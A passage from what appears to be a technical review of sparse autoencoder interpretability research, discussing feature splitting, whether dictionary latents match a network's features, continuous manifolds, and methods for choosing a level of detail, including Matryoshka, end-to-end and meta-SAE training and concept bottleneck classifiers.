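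- No atom depends on another, so each one appears without any given other atom at least some fixed share of the time.
- The strengths of the atoms in an input can take any combination of values, and no combination is much more or less likely than the others.
- Training brings the reconstruction error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every atom that is not among the m most common. A dictionary with m latents then recovers every atom for which

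pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. To recover an atom means to have a latent that points in nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so an atom that meets the condition continues to meet it in every larger dictionary.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to the square root of m, the number of latents. For a dictionary with 4,096 latents, that would be 64 atoms times an unknown constant. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

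A third theorem extends the principle to hierarchies and leads to the prediction that a lost parent latent should return in a large enough dictionary. This prediction was discussed with the examples of pets and first letters. The theory also predicts that many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one, and that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. If larger dictionaries only divided everything more finely, we would not expect the broad latents of a small dictionary to last.

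### Which latents persist

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million embeddings of text, and increased the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest SAE to 128 in the largest.

They paired latents one to one across dictionaries and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity of the decoder directions was at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

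The larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones, but more narrow ones. By contrast, k-means, which sorts inputs into a chosen number of separate groups, made all the groups smaller when that number increased.

To test the prediction about different texts, they trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five collections, including one that contained only datasets built from Wikipedia and one that excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary had a match in another. With principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data varies most, at most 15% of directions matched across collections, and the median was 1%. Similarity between the texts therefore doesn't seem to be enough to explain the SAEs' agreement.

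Matches this close would almost never occur by chance, since two random directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. But a threshold of 0.7 doesn't guarantee that two latents mean the same thing. A "pet" latent has a similarity of 0.71 with a latent that combines "pet" and "dog" equally, so "pet" could count as persistent even if the larger dictionary had replaced it with "dog" and "cat". Comparing activations has a similar weakness, because a latent that fires on half of another's inputs can have a correlation of about 0.7 with it.

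A stricter rule avoids this problem by accepting a pair only if neither latent has another match above the threshold. It would reject both pairs formed by "pet" and its two replacements. Under this rule, 25% to 57% of directions still matched across the text collections, nearly as many as before, so cases like "pet" can't account for most of the agreement between those dictionaries.

The researchers also looked for hierarchies in the largest Gemini dictionary and found 114,762 pairs in which one latent seems to be the parent of another. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. On three sets of labelled data, for first letters, places and species, the dictionaries detected each level of the hierarchy best at one of the two largest sizes. No dictionary could reliably detect a city's continent from its name alone, so the researchers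 embedded questions such as "what continent is Lima in" instead. The features we find in a representation can therefore depend on what the model has been asked.

Persistence shows that a dictionary's contents are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the latents match units the network itself uses. A topic that is common in many kinds of text might have a stable latent even if the network had no special unit for it. Persistence also doesn't show that the list of latents is finite, because their number was still growing at the largest dictionary size.

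The largest dictionaries for the two embedding models had about 11,000 latents (8% of the total) whose activations matched at a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 at 0.5. Some of the matches are surprisingly specific, such as latents for mechanical bearings and trigonometric half-angle identities. The unmatched latents could be real atoms that only one dictionary found, or they could be peculiar to one model or one training run.

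All of these results come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models next. The theory's predictions also depend on setting the number of active latents about right.

### Counts that level off

If a network has a finite number of features, the number we find should stop growing once the dictionary is large enough. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length keeps growing as the ruler gets shorter. To test whether the feature count levels off, they used a task simple enough to limit the number of possible meaningful features.

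The researchers trained networks with 64 hidden neurons to solve three four-bit parity problems, which meant determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They then trained SAEs with between 32 and 1,024 latents on the neurons' activations.

They did not simply count latents. They took each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over all inputs and calculated

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

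This count is the exponential of the entropy, which equals the number of equally active latents that would have the same entropy. Four latents with equal shares give a count of 4. If one latent has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, the count is about 1.2.

Bereska and colleagues found that with a sparsity coefficient λ of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01, it kept growing at every size they tested, and at 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. They attribute the growth at 0.01 to splitting, in which the SAE divides one feature of the network into arbitrary pieces. They interpret the plateau as a sign that the measure reflects the network's structure.

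The result shows that splitting doesn't always continue as the dictionary grows, but the penalty may have produced the plateau. Dorrell's analysis shows that a new latent is not worth adding if the error it would remove is small compared with λ, so a larger λ can stop splitting while some real detail is still missing. The count at the plateau would then reflect λ as well as the network. The researchers warn that absolute counts vary with the SAE's settings and recommend comparing only networks measured in the same way.

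The measure can also level off while the number of latents keeps rising, because it gives little weight to rare ones. If a latent with 1% of the total activation splits into two equal halves, the measure rises by only 0.7%. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active, but the measure was 5,600. A plateau therefore does not show whether rare features remain to be found.

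A plateau is also much harder to judge in a language model than in a parity network. The researchers could call further divisions spurious in the parity task because they knew roughly what the network had to represent. With a language model, we would already have to know the features to tell whether the plateau had come at the right point.

### Features that vary continuously

The theory and experiments so far have assumed that features are separate, countable items. But many properties, such as temperature, age and colour, vary smoothly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that networks often represent such properties as curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds, rather than as single directions.

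The researchers gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one property, such as the day of the week or the temperature. The model's activations lay along curves, with similar values close together. The researchers then changed the activations step by step from one value to another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses the curve, including the positions between the named values.

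This matters for splitting. Suppose, for example, that a network represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius one, and an SAE covers the circle with n evenly spaced latents, only one of which is active at a time. The squared error is largest for a point halfway between two neighboring latents, where it equals sin²(π/n).

| Latents | Each latent covers about | Largest squared error |
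|---|---|---|
| 4 | a season | 0.5 |
| 12 | a month | 0.07 |
| 52 | a week | 0.004 |
| 365 | a day | 0.00007 |

Adding latents always lowers the error but never brings it to zero. A researcher who looked at these dictionaries would see a "summer" latent split into months and then into weeks, each with a clear meaning. But the network itself would contain none of these divisions, because it represents the time of year only as a circle.

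Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, because each latent covers one patch of the manifold. In the alternative, which they call capture, a small, fixed group of latents describes the whole manifold together. In the example, four latents are enough to reconstruct every date exactly if two can be active at once. Two of them point along the axes of the plane, for instance towards midwinter and the spring equinox, and the other two point in the opposite directions.

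This solution isn't unique. If we turn all four directions by 20 degrees, they still reconstruct every date with the same number active at once. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason dictionaries from different training runs disagree, since several equally good sets of directions can describe the same manifold. The individual latents would then have little meaning apart from the group.

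They found that SAEs actually do something in between, which they call dilution. Some latents cover narrow patches, others cover wide ones, and many are redundant. In artificial data made from known manifolds, SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. With fewer, each manifold was scattered across unrelated groups of latents, and with more, many redundant latents fired on each point. The researchers could still recover the manifolds afterwards by looking for groups of latents that tend to fire together or exclude one another.

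They conclude that interpretability should treat these geometric objects, and not only individual directions, as basic units. But their mathematical model of additive manifolds is a working assumption, and they say it is an open question whether real representations are manifolds in the strict sense.

Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atoms. If the strengths of several atoms rise and fall together, their sum can trace a curve even if the atoms' directions are unrelated. They show that small sets of latents reproduce the manifolds for dates and colours written as hex codes, the six-character codes used on web pages. The colour latents also respond to colours in ordinary text and in images, so they don't seem tied to one set of prompts.

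This shows that atoms could produce the curves, but not that they do. Atoms and a curve can describe the same points equally well. The uniqueness theorem would be a reason to prefer the atoms only if its assumptions held. It doesn't apply to the four latents for the time of year, because opposite directions cancel out. Other atoms might describe the circle without cancelling, but the theorem also requires atoms to occur in every combination, including each without the others. If the atoms that represent a date only occur together, in proportions fixed by the date's position on the curve, the theorem gives no reason to prefer them.

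### Where the findings are compatible

The stitching results are what the atomic theory predicts. If a small dictionary recovers only the most common atoms, a larger one should contain many latents that the small one lacks. Leask and colleagues asked how many latents in the larger dictionary are new, while Peng and colleagues asked how many from the smaller one survive in the larger one, and both numbers can be high.

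Both groups also found latents that look like mixtures, but in dictionaries of different sizes. In GPT-2, latents from a large dictionary broke down into parts like the latents of a smaller one, while in the embedding models, latents from small dictionaries broke down into latents from the largest. Each decomposition uses one dictionary's directions as the standard, so neither can show by itself which dictionary has the simpler units. To settle that, we would need evidence from outside the dictionaries, such as the effects of changing one part of the representation while leaving the others alone.

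Sparsity may explain much of the disagreement. The GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 to 98,304 latents, but their L0 rose only from 35 to 44 because the sparsity penalty stayed the same. In the embedding models, the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128. If GPT-2 represents well over 40 features on a typical input, its large dictionaries would have had to combine some of them. Nobody seems to have checked this by repeating the meta-SAE experiment on large dictionaries with more active latents. If the combined features then appeared as separate latents, the mixtures in GPT-2 would be a result of allowing too few active latents. If "Einstein" still broke down into scientist and German, that would be harder to explain with the atomic theory.

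A network could represent some things, such as Arabic script or John Coltrane, with separate features and others, such as dates and temperatures, with continuous curves. Splitting would then end in some parts of a dictionary and continue without limit in others, so a single count of the network's features would have no clear meaning.

Even if the atomic theory is right, the network's atoms would not all be at the same level of detail. Food, potatoes and hash browns would be separate atoms, although each is a kind of the one before. A unit would be monosemantic if it followed one atom, whether broad or narrow, so a latent for food and a latent for hash browns could both qualify. A latent that fired only on potatoes and rice would not, unless the network had an atom for the two together. To apply this standard, we would need a dictionary large enough to contain the relevant atoms and a way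 to check that it does.

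## Ways to choose a level of detail

Nobody can yet check whether a dictionary contains the network's own features, so researchers need another criterion for when to stop splitting latents. They have proposed several, which differ on when a further split is worthwhile.

### The shortest description

One way to choose is to keep a split if it shortens the description of the network's activations. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending the activations to a receiver who must rebuild them to within an agreed error. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each activation, the active latents and their strengths. The description length is the total number of bits sent. With enough data, the decoder's share of that total is negligible.

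If a dictionary has n latents and each strength takes B bits, describing one activation takes at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ n)

bits, because log₂ n bits are enough to pick out one latent among n. Using fewer active latents lowers the first factor, but it usually requires a larger dictionary, which raises the second.

For a published GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token if each strength takes 7 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens is the other extreme. Ayonrinde and colleagues put its description length at 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006, so they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The SAE still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin.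 The comparison also unfairly favors the SAE, because its reconstruction explains only 93% of the variance while the other two are exact.

A short description can still be hard to understand. A complicated nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but each latent's contribution would then depend on which others were active. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people be able to understand each latent separately and then combine the explanations. Ordinary SAEs meet this requirement because the decoder adds the latents' contributions together.

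They use a toy case to show how this rule differs from sparsity. Two features, A and B, are each either present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B, and both fire when both features are present. A second dictionary has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", so no more than one fires at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. If A and B occur with probabilities p and r, and occur together with probability q, the first dictionary has an L0 of p + r and the second has an L0 of p + r − q, so the second is always better when judged by sparsity alone.

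The description length can favour either dictionary. If a latent is on with probability p, telling the friend whether it is on takes an average of H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of two outcomes with shares p and 1 − p. The two dictionaries therefore cost

- two latents: H(p) + H(r)
- three latents: H(p − q) + H(r − q) + H(q)

The table applies these formulas to two features that are each present on 10% of inputs.

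| Correlation between A and B | Inputs with both | Bits with two latents | Bits with three latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 0.16 | 2.4% | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.938 | 0.837 |

The boundary is at a correlation of about 0.16, where A and B occur together about two and a half times as often as by chance. For features that are each present on only 1% of inputs, the boundary correlation drops to about 0.02, but the features still have to occur together 2.7 times as often as by chance. This ratio stays about the same for even rarer features.

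By this standard, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text is not worth having if separate latents for "the" and for machine learning reconstruct the activation equally well, because "the" is about as common in machine-learning text as in any other. The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* describes the many latents for the letter "P" in different contexts as undesirable splitting. It considers splitting desirable when, for example, narrower latents, such as one for category theory, replace a general latent for mathematical terminology.

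But features can often occur together without being the same thing. The words "doctor" and "hospital" presumably appear together far more than 2.7 times as often as they would by chance, so the shortest description could well include a latent for the pair.

Hierarchies cause a related problem. In an example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. If the "animal" latent fires on every animal, including birds, the "animal" and "bird" latents together take H(0.1) + H(0.05), or 0.755 bits, to describe. If the "animal" latent does not fire on birds, the total falls to 2 × H(0.05), or 0.573 bits. In an ordinary dictionary, this absorption makes the description shorter as well as sparser.

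Their remedy is to arrange the latents in a tree and send the "bird" latent's activation only when the "animal" latent is on. This takes H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.5), or 0.569 bits, slightly less than the version with absorption, and the "animal" latent has no gaps. Researchers would need a different kind of SAE to benefit from this, not just a different way of choosing between existing ones.

To apply the rule, a researcher sets an acceptable error and trains a range of SAEs that meet it. They then round the latents' activations as coarsely as the error allows, calculate the entropy of each latent's activations, and choose the SAE with the lowest total. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Small dictionaries with many active latents learned fragments of digits, and large ones with few active latents learned something close to whole digits from the training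 images. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for longer strokes that could appear in several digits. This is a sensible level of detail for handwriting, but the team did not run the same test on a language model.

The evidence from language models is less favourable. When Bricken and colleagues scored their dictionaries by total information in 2023, some with hundreds of latents active per input scored better than sparser ones because they reconstructed the activations more accurately. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid that comparison by fixing the reconstruction error first. However, the chosen level of detail then depends on that error, since a stricter limit can require distinctions that a looser one does not. Ayonrinde and colleagues also cite an earlier note in which the Anthropic group found that, on synthetic data, a change in the entropy marked the dictionary size that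 matched the true number of features.

### Several levels at once

A researcher can also avoid choosing between a broad latent and its narrower variants by training a dictionary to keep both. Bussmann and colleagues do this with Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. The latents are in a fixed order, and the first m of them must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, for several values of m. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

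loss = ‖x − x̂ₘ₁‖² + ‖x − x̂ₘ₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where n is the full dictionary size. In their largest experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the nested sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

The example of pets and dogs shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the "pet" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "dog" latent is not, and a text has the activation pet + dog. If the "pet" latent fires, the inner dictionary leaves a squared error of 1, because it has no latent for dogs. If the "dog" latent represents the whole activation, the full dictionary reconstructs it exactly, but the inner dictionary has no active latents, so its error is 2. In an ordinary SAE, absorption would remove one active latent without increasing the error.

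In the children's-story model, an ordinary dictionary had lost "Lily" from its latent for female words. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female words as well as a separate one for "Lily". On Gemma, Bussmann and colleagues used the first-letter tests described earlier to compare their design with an otherwise similar BatchTopK SAE. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE.

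Reconstruction was slightly worse. At the same L0, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the comparison SAE. At higher values of L0, the language model's predictions were about equally good when either SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations. Training with five nested sizes took about 50% longer. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed the same on almost all of the benchmarks, while other designs often got worse.

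First letters are a favourable test, however, because they are common enough for an inner dictionary to include them. For a rarer concept, the general latent and its specific variants might all lie in the outermost group, outside the first 30,720 latents. That group has 34,816 latents, more than half of the dictionary, and the nested loss does nothing to prevent absorption within it. The researcher's choice of nested sizes affects which general concepts avoid absorption.

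Results also differ on whether Matryoshka latents are as easy to explain as ordinary ones. Bussmann and colleagues found that they scored similarly to BatchTopK latents. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they scored lower than ordinary TopK latents when a language model predicted their activations from a written explanation. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost dictionary. Peter and Søgaard trained on 50 million tokens from an early layer of the same model, whereas Bussmann and colleagues used 500 million from a middle layer, which may explain some of the difference.

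Peter and Søgaard compared nesting with the simpler method of sorting an ordinary SAE's latents by mean squared activation and keeping only the first few thousand. A dictionary of about 65,000 latents cut to 16,000 reconstructed activations better than one trained with 16,000, but a dictionary of 32,000 cut to 16,000 did better still. They suggest that the largest dictionary did worse than the 32,000 one because of splitting, since a larger dictionary spreads the importance of a broad latent across several narrow ones, and sorting can't recombine them.

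### Effect on the network's output

Both rules so far judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations, even though the network may ignore some of what the activations contain. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, train SAEs on the network's output instead. They insert the SAE's reconstruction into the network, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the output probabilities move from their original values. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The loss is

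loss = KL divergence + λ‖z‖₁

Training changes only the SAE, not the network's weights. If a distinction makes no difference to the network's output, recording it doesn't lower an end-to-end SAE's loss.

This loss allows the SAE to produce the right output by an unusual route, such as by using a later calculation that normally serves another purpose in the network. To make this less likely, Braun and colleagues trained a second version with an extra term that penalizes differences between later layers' activations and their original values.

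They compared both versions with an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 Small. The table gives the results for three dictionaries that worsen the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training | L0 | Live latents | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct this layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

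More than half of the ordinary SAE's active latents were unnecessary, judged by the output. Splitting tends to produce latents with similar decoder directions, so the researchers also measured the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour. Compared with the ordinary SAE, the average was 0.166 lower for the SAE trained only on the output and 0.04 lower for the one that also matched later layers.

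This measure is only a rough guide to splitting. When Braun and colleagues varied the sparsity of a single kind of SAE, the dictionaries with fewer live latents had latents that were more alike, which they had not expected. So they also looked at individual latents in groups where the dictionaries differed. In one group, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the SAE trained to match the output and later layers had latents that fired on "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts. The pattern was reversed in the group for the token that marks the boundary between documents, which contained 48 latents from the output-trained SAE and only two from the ordinary one.

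A later layer provides clearer evidence that some distinctions are unimportant to the network. There, the ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a pattern that hardly affected the network's output. These latents had no obvious shared meaning, and all pointed away from the direction along which the activations varied most. The output-trained SAE had two such latents. When the researchers replaced the activations' component along this direction with values taken from other texts, at every position except the first, the output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 directions.

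However, training on the output doesn't solve the problem of blue squares, because the loss still includes the sparsity penalty, and a combined latent lowers that penalty without changing the output. The method removes distinctions that the network ignores, but it doesn't determine whether a distinction that the network uses belongs in one latent or two.

The SAEs trained only on the output also learned quite different latents from different random starting points. Many sets of latents can apparently produce the same output, so matching the output doesn't determine a single level of detail. The SAEs trained to match later layers as well were much more consistent across starting points. Both kinds took two to three and a half times as long to train as an ordinary SAE.

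### Penalizing divisible latents

The blue-square problem suggests another rule, which is that a latent should not be easy to build from simpler parts. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turns the meta-SAE, which earlier researchers used to take finished latents apart, into part of the training. A small meta-SAE tries to rebuild the main SAE's decoder directions, and the main SAE incurs a penalty when it succeeds. If dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's copy, the penalty for that latent is

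pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

The researcher chooses σ², which controls how quickly the penalty falls as the copy gets worse. With σ² = 1 and directions of length one, a perfect copy gives a penalty of 1, a copy with a squared error of one half gives 0.61, and a copy of all zeros gives 0.37. Training adds the average penalty over all latents, multiplied by another coefficient, to the ordinary loss. It alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE.

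In the main experiment, on one layer of GPT-2 Large, the SAE had 20,480 latents and the meta-SAE trained jointly with it had 1,800. An ordinary SAE trained on the same data had one latent for the word "too" that fired for both of its senses, "excessively" and "also". The jointly trained SAE had a separate latent for each sense. In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary latent for "cookies" covered both the food and the files websites store in a browser. Joint training produced one latent for the food and two for the files.

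In Levinson's tests, separating the senses of a word did not always make the latents easier to explain. Levinson scored explanations by asking a language model to distinguish real examples from ones in which random tokens had replaced the most strongly activating tokens. A score of 1 means the model was always right, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The original "too" latent scored 0.73, while the latents that replaced it scored 0.68 for the sense "excessively" and 0.17 for the sense "also". The original "cookies" latent scored 0.49, compared with 0.55 for the food latent and 0.35 and 0.54 for the two web latents.

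The separation also seems incomplete. Levinson used the φ coefficient, the correlation between two latents when each is treated as on or off, to measure how often latents fire together. The two new latents for "too" had φ values of 0.71 and 0.80 with the original. If these new latents never fired together, the squares of their values could not add up to more than 1, but they add up to 1.14. For the food latent and the first web latent, with values of 0.74 and 0.88, the sum is 1.31. In both cases, the two latents must sometimes fire on the same tokens.

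Across the whole GPT-2 dictionary, joint training reduced the average size of φ by 7.5% and raised the average explanation score by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, but increased the reconstruction error by 9.3%. Levinson chose these settings from nine combinations, mainly because they reduced φ the most, whereas φ rose with the strongest penalty.

The comparison also depends heavily on a single ordinary SAE, whose average φ was 0.00227. Four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215, and the jointly trained one had about 0.00210, so the reduction relative to those four is only about 2%. Levinson describes the results for Gemma as only directional because the SAEs had not finished training.

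The penalty can also fall on latents that are already clean. Suppose many latents combine blue with various shapes, and the meta-SAE learns "blue" as one of its parts. It can then rebuild "blue square" easily, which the penalty is meant to discourage. But it can rebuild a clean "blue" latent even more easily, with a single part, so that latent is penalized too. This happens because the penalty depends on how well the meta-SAE can copy a direction, regardless of how many parts it needs. Also, not every divisible latent is a mistake. Levinson accepts that the "Einstein" latent may be worth having even though a meta-SAE can break it down.

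### Choosing by the task

Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers choose the dictionary size that suits their task, unless they find a better way to identify basic units. A split is then worth having if it improves results on that task. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the usual method, training SAEs of several sizes and evaluating each one, takes a lot of compute.

The best dictionary size depends on the task, as the base64 example shows. A researcher who wants to remove all base64 from a collection of documents can use the single latent from the smallest dictionary. In the larger dictionary, which has three base64 latents, the best one finds only 60% of the tokens under the invented shares used earlier, so its F1 score is 0.75 even if it never fires on anything else. A researcher looking for messages hidden in base64 can instead use the third latent in the larger dictionary,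 because the single latent can't distinguish those messages from encoded images.

This approach gives a checkable result without requiring a theory of the network's true features. But it needs a task with known answers, which someone looking for behaviour that nobody has thought of doesn't have. Choosing a dictionary that does well on familiar tasks could hide the behaviour they are looking for. For example, if Bricken and colleagues had tested only how well a dictionary detects base64, they would have had no reason to train one large enough to contain the third base64 latent.

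### Where the rules disagree

Nobody seems to have applied all these rules to the same split, but we can work out roughly what each would imply for base64.

With the same shares, specifying which of the three latents is active takes about 1.35 more bits per base64 token (the entropy calculated earlier) than describing a single latent. If a single latent keeps the reconstruction error within the agreed limit, the shortest description uses one. Otherwise, the split is worth the extra bits. A Matryoshka SAE could keep a general base64 latent in an inner dictionary and add narrower latents in the outer ones, if the inner dictionary were large enough to include base64.

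End-to-end training would probably favour separate latents for letters and digits, because the model's predictions differ after them. But if the tokenizer kept every digit separate, distinguishing letters from digits in a random base64 string would help the model's predictions much less, and one latent might be enough. The appropriate level of detail for the same text could therefore depend on how the tokenizer splits it.

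The penalty on divisible latents would apply to the three latents if their decoder directions shared a large "base64" component, because a meta-SAE could learn that component and use it to rebuild most of each direction. The fact that the distinction between the three latents helps the model's predictions would matter less.

If a researcher needs to detect base64 at more than one level of detail, starting with the narrow latents is safer. They can be combined into a general detector that fires whenever any of the three does, whereas a single general latent doesn't show which kind of base64 activated it. The researcher still has to find all the latents that belong together, including any that have absorbed particular strings, and a larger dictionary makes that search longer.

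## What networks built to be interpretable should aim for

If a dictionary is too coarse or too fine, a researcher can train another one without changing the network. A network built with readable units computes with those units, so changing them changes what it can do. Its designer therefore has to settle the level of detail before or during training. In existing designs, that level comes from a list of concepts that people write, the classes the network has to tell apart, or a limit on the connections between units.

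### Concept lists written by people

A concept bottleneck model predicts its answer from a list of human concepts, so whoever writes the list sets the granularity. If the list contains "dark feathers", a unit is trained to match people's labels of dark feathers, and it is monosemantic relative to that list even if it fires on both black and brown birds.

A list of concepts that is too coarse limits how accurate the model can be. Suppose two equally common bird species differ only in color, one black and the other brown. If each concept is a yes or no and the list has only "dark feathers", the model receives the same description for both species and can't classify them correctly more than half the time, however good the rest of the network is.

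A finer list removes this limit but requires more labelling. CUB-2011, a widely used set of bird photographs, has 312 attributes and 5,994 training images, so labelling every attribute in every training image takes about 1.9 million judgements, and each further attribute adds about 6,000 more.

People also agree less about fine distinctions. Word senses are a useful comparison, because dictionaries divide them more or less finely. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that expert reviewers' agreement on the fine senses in WordNet, a large database of English words, was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. On the hard items, the best language models chose the right fine sense about 65% of the time, but 87% to 89% when related senses counted as one. Merging senses can't lower accuracy, but the size of the rise shows that about two thirds of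 the errors were confusions between related senses. A concept bottleneck trained on labels that fine would have to learn distinctions that the people labeling its data disagree about.

How a model combines its concepts matters too. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) started with lists of more than 100 concepts, removed some at random and retrained several kinds of model on the rest. Models that add up weighted evidence from the concepts became more accurate as the list grew, while models that use logical rules became less accurate. A rule such as "red beak and white breast and long tail" fails if any of its parts is wrong. If each concept is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all the concepts in a ten-concept rule are right 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a hundred-concept rule. A finer list that covers the same ground is also longer, so these results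 are evidence about granularity, but only indirect evidence, because removing concepts at random changes how much a list covers and not how fine each concept is.

Designers can use the task to choose a shorter list of concepts. *ReCBM* (2026) starts with an empty set and adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that best preserves the accuracy of both the concepts and the final answer. One resulting set for white blood cells contains only seven concepts, including an irregular nucleus and red granules.

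*AnyBottle* (2026) needs no labelled concepts. It takes candidates from an SAE and adds those that most reduce the disagreement between the bottleneck and an existing "teacher" model. It defends coarse concepts by arguing that if the factor separating the classes is coarse, a coarse concept is sufficient and isn't a shortcut for something finer. For example, "has feathers" is enough to sort birds from cars, and a unit for each type of feather would add nothing.

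This defence depends on knowing what really separates the classes. If the teacher distinguishes birds from cars by the sky behind them, the bottleneck will contain "sky", because the method selects concepts that agree with the teacher, whether or not they are correct. If somebody later wants to separate gulls from sparrows, a bottleneck with only "has feathers" can't do it, because both have feathers.

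### Dividing a classifier's units by clustering

An image classifier can also learn its own concepts. MonoQPM, designed by Norrenbrock and colleagues, starts with the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), the classifier mentioned earlier that connects each class to at most five units, which the designers call "features". Every connection has the same weight, so the score for "western gull" is the sum of up to five activations. The designers chose five because people can keep about that many things in mind at once.

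Building a QPM starts with training an ordinary network. An optimisation step then selects a few of its units that differ from one another and connects them to classes they correlate with. Further training adjusts the units but keeps the connections fixed.

With only 50 units for 396 classes of birds and cars, classes have to share units, and each unit serves about 40 classes. The designers want a unit to learn one concept common to all its classes, but 40 classes may have nothing useful in common. Training rewards the unit for being active whenever any of its classes is present, so a unit shared by gulls and sparrows can learn to detect both.

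MonoQPM divides such units after training, one at a time:

1. It takes the training images that the network classifies correctly and whose class is connected to the unit.
2. For each image, it records how much of each channel in the earlier layers is active.
3. It reduces these numbers to a single one, chosen so that images of different classes lie far apart.
4. It groups the images into clusters along this line and treats each cluster as a concept.
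5. It connects each class to every concept that contains a large enough share of its images.

In one example, a unit for birds splits into two clusters, white seabirds and sparrows. About two thirds of the images of the parakeet auklet, a small seabird, fall into one cluster and the rest into the other, so the class keeps both concepts.

The number of clusters comes from the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a standard formula that balances how well a model fits the data against how complicated it is. For m clusters and N images, it is

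BIC(m) = (3m − 1) ln N − 2 ln L

where L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit with m bell-shaped clusters. MonoQPM uses the m with the lowest value. Each additional cluster has three new parameters (its centre, its width and its share of the images), so it adds 3 ln N to the first term. With 1,000 images, this is about 20.7, and a further cluster is worth having only if it raises ln L by more than 10.4.

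On a new image, MonoQPM treats a concept as present only if the unit's highest-scoring class belongs to that concept. A photograph of a gull no longer raises sparrow scores through the shared unit. The top prediction stays the same, so ordinary accuracy can't measure whether the split helped.

Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore used conformal prediction, in which a classifier gives a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. They calibrated the sets on separate images so that a chosen share of them, called the coverage, contain the right class. Smaller sets at the same coverage are more informative, and false activation on unlikely classes makes the sets larger. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, MonoQPM reached 88% coverage with sets 66% as large as those of the original QPM.

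### Is the best number in the network or the task?

To see how the benefit depends on the number of concepts, the team used a simpler method that groups a unit's classes by their similarity in the original network and can produce any number of groups. They applied it to a QPM trained on the mixture of bird and car photographs. The prediction sets were most efficient at an average of about two concepts per unit, and less efficient with fewer or more.

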